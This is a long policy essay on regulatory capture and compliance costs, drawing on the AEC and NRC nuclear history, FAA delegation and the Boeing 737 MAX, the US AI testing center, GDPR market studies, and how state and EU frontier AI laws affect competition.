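Reactor size mattered because a core keeps producing heat after it shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, that heat can melt the core. For small reactors, the AEC had relied on the containment building, the heavy structure around the reactor, to hold in the radioactive material. In 1967 a task force concluded that the containment of a large reactor might fail after a meltdown. Public safety now depended on the emergency core cooling system, which pumps water into the core after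 a leak. Engineers had barely tested such systems.

The AEC had been planning a test reactor for this purpose since the early 1960s. Poor management and reduced funding delayed it, and the agency moved money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder program. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary experiments on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break. The model differed from a real reactor in too many ways to prove that real systems would fail, but the result cast doubt on the methods the AEC used to predict such accidents.

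The agency tried to keep the results quiet and withheld them even from the Joint Committee. Utilities were demanding faster licensing, and the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder. In June 1971 the AEC announced interim rules for cooling systems before its task force had finished studying the problem. The rules limited the heat a reactor could generate and could require some plants to reduce output. News of the tests got out anyway. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear power, called the rules vague and meaningless in practice, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its reservations.

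The AEC held 135 days of public hearings on the interim rules between January 1972 and July 1973, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Testimony revealed that the AEC's experts disagreed about the value of the rules. The dispute reached the front pages and damaged the agency's credibility. The final version made only small changes to the interim rules, though Walker and Wellock consider these changes important.

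Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the early AEC is a doubtful case of capture. Utilities and manufacturers benefited from its leniency, but much of the pressure to be lenient came from politicians and from the agency's own ambitions. Limiting lobbying may therefore not be enough to protect safety decisions, because a duty to promote an industry can distort them even when the industry is hesitant.

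### What changed when Congress split the agency

Critics of nuclear power wanted to break up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) because it policed the technology it was promoting. President Nixon also wanted a new agency, partly to speed up licensing after the Arab oil embargo of 1973. In *Public Law 93-438* (1974), Congress declared that separating regulation from the AEC's other work was in the public interest. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety rules on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025), and a new energy research agency took over development. The bill that a Senate committee sent to the floor also gave the research agency the AEC's national laboratories and extensive technical staff.

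The NRC made the final decisions on safety, so officials responsible for developing nuclear power could no longer easily override it. But it did the same licensing work as the AEC's regulatory staff and inherited many of their assumptions, along with rules built around the light-water reactor. The staff had assumed, for example, that a serious loss of cooling water would most likely begin with a large pipe breaking.

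In March 1979 a valve stuck open and began the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced the flow to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but neither the NRC nor the industry had collected and circulated the information.

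President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* called for changes in the NRC's organization, procedures and, above all, attitudes. The commission wrote that after years without evidence of injury to the public, the belief that plants were safe enough had become a conviction. The plant's training program had met the NRC's standards for operators, but the investigators found the standards themselves "shallow", as Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety* reported. The NRC then tightened its requirements for training and testing operators, placed at least two inspectors at each plant site and set up an office to study malfunctions across the industry. It made these changes only after a serious accident, four years after Congress had removed the conflict of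 interest.

The NRC's independence is also less secure than it once appeared. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of its regulations, and in June he dismissed Commissioner Chris Hanson, the first sitting member a president had removed, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. Some reform may have been overdue. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues write in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that the current changes are making the agency more efficient, but warn that going further without care could undermine its independence and public confidence in it.

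### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

The FAA kept a duty to promote its industry for much longer. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required it to foster civil aviation as well as keep it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, and critics accused the FAA of being too protective of a fast-growing low-cost airline. Congress removed "promoting" from the agency's statutory goals that year and made safety its highest priority. The change was modest, since the law still required the FAA to encourage and develop civil aeronautics. The legislators who negotiated the final text said they were addressing a public perception and did not intend to change how the agency worked.

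The 1996 law also did not address the FAA's reliance on manufacturers. Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, its maker must show that the design meets federal standards. The FAA has long allowed manufacturers' engineers to check much of this work on its behalf. It used to appoint these engineers individually and deal with them directly. Under a system it created in 2005, a manufacturer could choose and manage them itself, subject to FAA supervision.

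Delegation saves money and uses knowledge that the FAA doesn't have. In March 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the certification work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

By then the arrangement was under scrutiny because of Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified in March 2017. Two crashes followed, killing 189 people on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and 157 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). On both flights, a faulty sensor led software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. The FAA staff who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know this and let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

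The fullest official account is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which its Democratic majority's staff prepared. It blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions and secrecy, along with "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, in words that Business Jet Traveler quoted. Several of its findings concern the Boeing employees who did the FAA's checking:

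- In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of those who replied reported undue pressure.
- Some of them knew that a Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, a delay that could be catastrophic in flight. The committee found no evidence that they told the FAA.

The committee also criticized FAA managers, who had at times sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. The agency issued new instructions for pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

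Other official inquiries criticized delegation itself less severely. In October 2019 an international panel of aviation regulators found that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough and that there were signs of undue pressure on Boeing's staff. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it.

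The clearest sign that capture weakened oversight is a law that Congress passed in 2018. Boeing and its trade association had lobbied for provisions in it that expanded delegation, and President Trump signed it 24 days before the Lion Air crash. The industry sought and obtained lighter supervision, although the provisions came too late to affect the certification of the 737 MAX and so cannot explain the crashes.

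### The 2020 reform and aviation's safety record

Congress partly reversed course in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers still choose employees to do the FAA's work, but the agency must approve each one, and supervisors who interfere with these employees can face fines. Companies must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The FAA must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating approval of a critical design feature. Congress kept delegation because it saw no practical way to certify aircraft without it.

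The best argument for delegation is that flying became much safer while regulators were using it. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the worldwide risk of dying in an air accident or attack fell from about 1 in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–1977 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. The main US airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one passenger.

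This record shows that a regulator can depend heavily on industry experts for decades while safety improves. It does not prove that delegation made flying safer, because aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control also improved. Aviation has some advantages that help explain its safety gains. Crashes are hard to hide and very expensive for manufacturers and airlines. In the United States, a separate body that neither regulates nor promotes aviation investigates crashes and publishes the causes. Regulators would have less chance to learn this way from a technology whose failures are harder to see, or whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe.

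### An AI testing center with few resources of its own

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed an FAA-like regime for AI, but the United States has no comparable agency. The nearest equivalent is a small center in the Commerce Department, which began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It evaluates models and helps develop voluntary standards. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying of AI models in 2025 that "we're not going to regulate" them.

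The center has promotional duties. In a March 2026 presentation, its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026), said the center's focus areas included spreading AI through the US economy and shaping international conditions to help other countries adopt American AI, alongside work on security. The conflict matters less than it did at the AEC, which could approve a dangerous reactor. CAISI cannot approve or block a model, so the main danger is that it will give false reassurance or keep quiet about a problem. Congress would recreate the conflict that led to the AEC's breakup if it gave the center licensing powers without removing the promotional work. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

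Its small budget is a more immediate problem. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put the center's funding for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, counting a federal loan, and estimated that even a minimal version would need $26 million a year for staff, computing and programs. Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the House bill, thinks it probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The center's leadership has also been unstable. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI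 Director* (2026).

Shortages of this kind can leave a testing body dependent on company reports. If the center had too little computing power, it would have to run fewer tests or ask developers to run them and send the results. It might also miss omissions in those results if it had too few specialists, just as the FAA did not notice how MCAS had changed.

The center has less power to obtain information than the FAA, which can refuse to certify an aircraft if the maker withholds it. The center relies on voluntary agreements with developers, according to SSTI, a group that follows innovation policy. It needs no permission to test a model that anyone can download, and in April 2026 it evaluated one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to NIST. Companies that keep their weights private decide how much the center sees, so its scrutiny could fall most heavily on open models.

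The center also uses outside expertise. In October 2026, Scale AI partnered with the center to publish DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). Scale sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Meta bought 49 percent of it in 2025. These ties are a reason to check the test carefully, but independent chemists can examine a published test far more easily than a developer's private safety analysis.

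None of this shows that AI companies captured the center. OpenAI has publicly asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which does not easily fit a simple account of companies keeping their inspector underfunded. Political control may be the more pressing concern. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. The administration was also planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited a report in The Information. Some critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others hope that the move will bring the center more influence and funding.

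Outsiders have little evidence to settle the matter because the center has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Members of Congress began asking why in August. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models that month but had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

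## How compliance costs can favour large firms

The argument that early AI rules will shield large firms from competition depends on fixed costs. Much of the cost of testing, record-keeping and legal advice is the same for a company with ten thousand customers as for one with ten million. How much this matters depends on how large compliance costs are relative to a new firm's other costs.

### Cost per unit and the decision to enter

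If a rule costs every firm the same fixed amount per year, firms that sell more units pay less per unit. Suppose two companies sell access to an AI service for $20 a month. Serving one subscriber costs $12 a month, which leaves $8 toward other expenses. A new law requires audits and reports that cost each company $3 million a year. The larger company has 10 million subscribers, so the law costs it 2.5 cents per subscriber per month. The smaller one has 50,000 subscribers, so it pays $5, more than half of the $8.

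Whether the small company survives the law depends on its other fixed costs, K, such as salaries and model training. With a margin of m on each unit, a firm breaks even when mq = K + F, where q is the number of units it sells and F is the fixed cost of compliance. The law therefore raises its break-even sales from K/m to (K + F)/m, a proportional increase of F/K. If K is $3.6 million a year, the small company made a profit of $1.2 million a year before the law and loses $1.8 million a year after it. The same law makes almost no difference to a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on its own models.

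| | Adapts an existing model | Trains its own leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Other fixed costs per year (K) | $3.6 million | $480 million |
| Subscribers needed without the rule | 37,500 | 5 million |
| Subscribers needed with the rule | 68,750 | 5.03 million |
| Increase (F/K) | 83 percent | 0.6 percent |

An established firm can ignore the one-off costs of compliance it has already paid, while a newcomer must count them along with the annual costs. A rule that is expensive to meet at first and cheap afterward can therefore keep new firms out without driving established ones away. Costs that rise in step with sales, such as a fee per user, do not favor large firms in this way. Legislators can also exempt small firms, as several AI laws do.

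The large company in this example is also $3 million a year worse off. It gains from the law only if smaller rivals leave the market or never enter it, so that it wins their customers or can charge more.

### How a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money

The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described the general case in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They contrasted the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. The firm may never recover those losses. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if the rivals stay in business, because their higher costs lead them to sell less or charge more.

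The strategy works if the price the firm can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. Suppose a rule raises the monthly cost of serving each subscriber by 50 cents for the large firm and by $3 for its rivals. The rivals raise their prices, so the large firm can charge $1 more per month without losing customers. If it sells 120 million monthly subscriptions a year, it pays an extra $60 million and takes in an extra $120 million.

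A purely fixed cost produces this result only if some rivals leave or stay out of the market, because it doesn't change the cost of serving one more customer. The price rise also depends on customers having no alternative. If they can download a capable model from a developer outside the law's reach, the large company may bear the cost and gain nothing.

### Websites and their suppliers after the GDPR

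Much of the best evidence on how new technology rules affect competition comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how organizations collect and use personal data. The EU passed it in 2016 and began enforcing it on May 25, 2018. It covers firms anywhere that target EU residents, and fines can reach 4 percent of a firm's global revenue. Any harm to competition found in the studies below could have occurred without capture.

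Most websites use outside suppliers to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and many of these suppliers receive visitors' personal data. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018. Their software appeared to each site as a visitor from France and recorded which suppliers the page contacted. One week after the deadline, the average number of suppliers per site had fallen 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4.

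Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones. Johnson and colleagues measured the resulting concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. The index rose by 17 percent across all suppliers, from 146 to 171, which is still very low. It rose by 25 percent in advertising alone, from 348 to 436. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen by 6 percent.

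Even these two companies lost business. The proportion of sites using Google Analytics, for instance, fell from 78.3 to 72.0 percent. Google and Facebook ended up with a larger share of a smaller market, and the study has no data on whether they then raised prices. The fixed-cost model explains little of this result, because the websites chose which suppliers to keep. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large suppliers may have offered a better product or better legal compliance. An AI law could have a similar effect if it made hospitals or banks nervous about buying from an unfamiliar developer.

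By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and overall concentration had returned to roughly their earlier levels, although advertising was still 6.3 percent more concentrated. The effect may have been temporary, or websites may have concluded that they could safely add suppliers again, since regulators imposed no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Two later events support the second explanation. Sites cut suppliers, and concentration rose, when the advertising industry revised its consent system in 2020 and again when France's regulator set an enforcement deadline in 2021. If it is right, stricter enforcement would have protected privacy better and shifted more of the market to the largest suppliers.

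A 2022 study by Peukert and colleagues, whose abstract PYMNTS reproduced, tracked more than 110,000 sites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose and Google gained market share. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (Miller, Skiera and Schmitt, 2024) examined visits to 6,387 websites, with visits by non-EU users to non-EU sites as the comparison group. After 18 months, the GDPR had reduced visits to the average site by about 10 percent. The smallest tenth of sites lost 21.5 percent and the largest tenth lost 9 percent, while some mid-sized groups lost only 6 or 7 percent. These losses grew over time. Some of the measured decline could come from visitors who refused tracking and became harder to count, although a check against data that did not depend on consent gave a similar result.

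### The missing apps

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported a much larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018. About a third of the available apps left the store around the time the GDPR took effect, and launches of new apps fell by 47 percent.

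The apps that left accounted for only about 3 percent of usage, as one would expect if a fixed cost had pushed out products with few users. Janßen and colleagues worry more about the apps that nobody launched. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as launches overall. This suggests that developers could predict very little about which apps would succeed, because otherwise higher costs would have discouraged only the unpromising ones.

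The researchers estimated the long-run harm by removing 47 percent of apps at random from the 2017 selection and using a model of consumer demand to value the rest. Consumer surplus, the value people get from apps beyond what they pay, fell by 32 percent. When the researchers assumed that developers had a little foresight about which apps would succeed, the loss was 17.5 percent. The modelled loss is substantial either way, but its size depends heavily on how well developers can predict success.

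A response from the University of Oxford (2022) offers a different explanation for the disappearances. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would soon have to meet a minimum technical standard, and then carried out its first large purge of outdated apps. On a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR deadline, Google's store lost 116,654 apps. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store had no comparable drop.

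Some of Janßen and colleagues' figures are consistent with Google purging the whole store. In the year after the GDPR deadline, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 percent in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. The researchers conclude that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but a store-wide purge would have produced the same pattern. Apps that requested sensitive data were about twice as likely as others to leave within a quarter, which suggests that the GDPR played a role, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

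The fall in launches is harder to blame on Google, because by late 2018 new apps had fallen by about half in Apple's store too. In a 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The GDPR probably discouraged new apps, but the claim that it drove out a third of existing ones is doubtful.

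### Did anyone count the privacy?

Janßen and colleagues tried to compare the GDPR's privacy gains with its losses. After the GDPR, the average app requested 1.32 sensitive permissions instead of 1.42. Using earlier estimates of what people would pay to avoid such requests, they valued the improvement at $1.13 to $11.25 per user per year, against a loss of $28.74 from having fewer apps. The comparison is fragile because the researchers put little weight on their dollar estimate of the loss, and their privacy figure leaves out benefits such as better security and the right to have data deleted.

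The evidence that privacy improved is better. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) compared 294 online publishers, some subject to the GDPR and some not, until December 2019. Tracking grew in both groups, but less among publishers subject to the law. The law left them with about four fewer trackers each, or 15 percent fewer, than they would otherwise have had. It had the most effect on trackers that collect and share personal data.

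This finding also makes the rebound that Johnson and colleagues saw harder to interpret. They had no comparison group, and websites' use of suppliers had been growing by about 6 percent a year before the deadline. A return to the old level could therefore mean either that the law had stopped having an effect or that it was still holding back growth. Their data also cannot rule out that concentration stayed higher than it would have been without the law.

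*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports two findings on what the GDPR cost companies. Frey and Presidente found that it cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1 percent, with smaller firms hit harder, and Demirer and colleagues found that it raised the effective cost of data for EU firms by 22 percent. The review also notes that privacy benefits do not appear in firms' accounts, so companies lobby against the costs while nobody lobbies for the benefits. Both studies therefore leave out these benefits, and neither shows whether Europeans are better or worse off overall.

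### Why mid-sized firms may pay the most

The fixed-cost model predicts that the burden of regulation falls steadily as firms grow, but American data show a more complicated pattern. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much of each firm's wage bill goes to complying with government rules, using records of the jobs at individual workplaces and descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. The average share was between 1.3 and 3.3 percent from 2002 to 2014, and the total came to $239 billion in 2014.

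Mid-sized firms bore the heaviest burden. A later version of the study, by Trebbi and Zhang, reports that the share of wages spent on compliance was about 47 percent larger at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms. The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* adds that mid-sized firms bore costs 18 percent higher than large ones. Fixed costs help explain why the burden falls as mid-sized firms grow large. The researchers also point to rules that vary with firm size and to uneven enforcement, both of which could spare the smallest firms.

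The estimates cover only firms' own staff and leave out outside advisers. In a summary published by the Cato Institute, the researchers cite industry surveys in which such advisers accounted for 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing, so the omission may be minor on average. It could matter more for a start-up that has no lawyer of its own. The data also exclude companies that never opened because compliance looked too expensive, which is the main concern of the moat argument.

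### Chips, data and talent

Companies that want to compete with the leading AI developers face enormous costs apart from those of regulation. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply it more cheaply than several. Training a model is very expensive, but serving another customer costs little, so the average cost falls as sales grow. The F/q arithmetic is the same as for compliance, with training as the fixed cost. Newcomers also need scarce chips, data and researchers. By 2023 several prominent start-ups had taken money from established technology companies, including OpenAI from Microsoft, Anthropic from Alphabet, and Cohere from Nvidia.

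Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold each year since 2016 and would exceed $1 billion by 2027. A $3 million compliance bill would be 0.3 percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run, and a $30 million bill would be 3 percent. Compliance costs of that size are unlikely to determine whether another company can challenge the leaders.

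Compliance costs could matter much more to developers with smaller budgets. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. A $3 million compliance bill would be more than half of that. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition among models somewhat behind the frontier, so a badly designed rule could do the most damage where customers have the most choice.

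Some rules also cost far more than an audit. A start-up with one product may run out of money during a six-month wait for official approval, whereas a large company can live on its other income. A developer of open models might be unable to buy insurance at any price against liability for everything strangers do with them. Scarce chips and talent already limit the number of challengers, so losing another to such rules matters more. Vipra and Korinek also warn that a concentrated AI market may lead to more regulatory capture, though they note that less competition could give developers more time for safety research.

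## Rules that apply only to the largest AI developers

Because fixed compliance costs burden small companies most, legislators who worry about competition often exempt them. California, New York and Illinois have each passed an AI safety law whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union (EU) reserves its strictest rules on general-purpose AI models for those that took the most computation to train. The simplest version of the moat argument doesn't apply to rules with such exemptions, but the exemptions could still help established firms indirectly, mainly by making it harder for a mid-sized company to become a large one.

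### What the laws require and whom they cover

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those the developer uses for later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and companies under common control had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

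Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model, giving facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, most of which involve death, injury or enormous damage. Large frontier developers have several further duties:

- They must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
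- They must summarize their risk assessments in each model report.
- They must normally send the state a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same limits and nearly the same duties. Both also make large developers file details of their ownership and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Illinois adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's pay to the result, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

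The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold and has no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a figure reached after hard bargaining in 2023. The developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can add models that fall below the threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

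| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Training computation | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ |
| Revenue limit for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
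| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Filing | No registration | Every two years | Every year | Notice within two weeks of meeting the limit |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of the state laws lists the companies it covers, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes for New York. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic, and 張's *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (2026) adds Google DeepMind and Meta. xAI probably qualifies too, because its affiliates' revenue counts and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took well over 10²⁶ operations. Amazon and Microsoft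 easily pass the revenue test, but outsiders often cannot tell how much computation a company has used. New York's oversight office must publish a list of the large developers that file, which should settle some of these cases.

The EU's rules cover more companies. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had each trained at least one, and so had Mistral, a French start-up whose revenue was then far below $500 million. The EU's strictest rules applied to Mistral in full, whereas the three states would have exempted a company like it on both tests.

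### How much compliance costs

Under the state laws, a company below the limits pays little or nothing to comply, while a company above them pays the full fixed cost. The laws therefore raise the largest developers' costs and leave most rivals' costs alone, which is the opposite of the strategy that Salop and Scheffman described.

DeepSeek's low-budget V3 model falls well below both limits. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters active at each step times the number of text fragments in the training data. For V3, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the EU's limit and a thirtieth of the American one.

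A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs far more. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40 percent of that. The run would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million, not counting salaries, data and failed experiments.

A developer that can afford such a run but earns less than $500 million has only the lighter duties and faces little risk of a penalty. Under all three laws, including New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only large frontier developers can be fined for missing reports and misleading statements.

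Estimates of what the rules cost developers above the limits are poor. In 2025 Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, used several AI models to estimate how much work an early version of New York's bill would create. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest figure comes to $562,000. Chatbots are a weak source for such numbers, and the estimate may leave out expensive safety tests or an audit, so the table also includes a program costing $10 million a year.

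| Annual revenue | $562,000 program | $10 million program |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.11 percent | 2 percent |
| $5 billion | 0.01 percent | 0.2 percent |
| $50 billion | 0.001 percent | 0.02 percent |

The larger program would cost about 1 percent of a $1 billion training run and about 7 percent of the $140 million run. That looks too small to stop a company that has already reached $500 million in revenue. But among the companies the laws cover, the smallest still pays the largest share of its revenue to comply. The exemption protects start-ups but leaves mid-sized challengers at a disadvantage, the group that already bears the heaviest compliance burden in Trebbi and Zhang's American data.

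The way New York and Illinois divide the regulator's costs could add to this disadvantage. Both laws charge each large developer a "pro rata" share without specifying what the share is proportional to. If an office costs $10 million a year and five companies split the bill equally, each pays $2 million, which is 0.4 percent of revenue for the smallest company and a negligible share for Google. Splitting the bill in proportion to revenue would remove the problem.

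Established developers had already done much of the work of complying. California's legislators noted in the law that the major developers had voluntarily published frameworks before it required them. Complying with a second or third state's law costs even less. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit.

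Both states also made their laws less costly for developers before finalizing them. New York's original version allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the 2026 amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California also lowered its maximum fine from $10 million. An earlier California draft required audits starting in 2030, a date the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee chose to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits.

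These changes look more like capture that weakens rules than capture that keeps out competitors. 張 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against New York's bill for a year, then supported it a month after the governor signed it. That does not prove that they caused the cuts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul said the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Matching California's law also spares companies some duplicated work. A claim of capture would need evidence that lobbying, rather than these reasons, persuaded the governor and that the public was worse off as a result.

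### The jump at $500 million

A company that crosses the revenue limit takes on the whole compliance cost at once. If compliance costs $10 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit, it needs another $50 million in annual revenue to earn the same profit as it did just below the limit.

Limits of this kind can discourage growth. French firms with 50 or more employees face extra labor rules, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many French firms stop at 49 employees. A company growing by 5 percent a year would take about two years to make up the $50 million and might be tempted to stay small. One growing by 50 percent a year would take about three months. Successful AI companies have tended to grow fast, so they are unlikely to deliberately stay below $500 million, although a slower-growing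 developer might prefer to sell itself to a larger one. A sale would not avoid the duties, because the laws add together the revenue of companies under common control.

The Illinois audit adds to what a company must do once it passes the limit. Auditors must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and be financially independent of the client. Latham & Watkins thinks few firms will qualify at first and advises large developers to look for auditors now. A company that passes the limit after the audits begin in 2028 gets 90 days before the duty applies, but its larger competitors may already have hired the best auditors. If it cannot find an auditor in time, it risks a fine of up to $1 million, but the state cannot take its models off the market for that reason.

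European fines are potentially more serious for a smaller company because the maximum is 3 percent of revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €50 billion in revenue could be fined up to €1.5 billion. For companies with less than €500 million in revenue, the maximum is €15 million, which is 15 percent of revenue for a company with €100 million. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and need not charge the maximum, but investors may still worry about it.

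### Andrew Ng's objection to compute thresholds

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research group, criticized compute thresholds when President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting to the government. He argued that as computing gets cheaper, small companies without big legal departments will cross a fixed threshold that once covered only the largest ones. He also expected reporting duties to become heavier over time, as tax codes tend to. Ng would regulate applications instead. In 2024 he argued that the law should address harmful applications of AI, which he compared to an electric motor that can drive a blender or guide a bomb.

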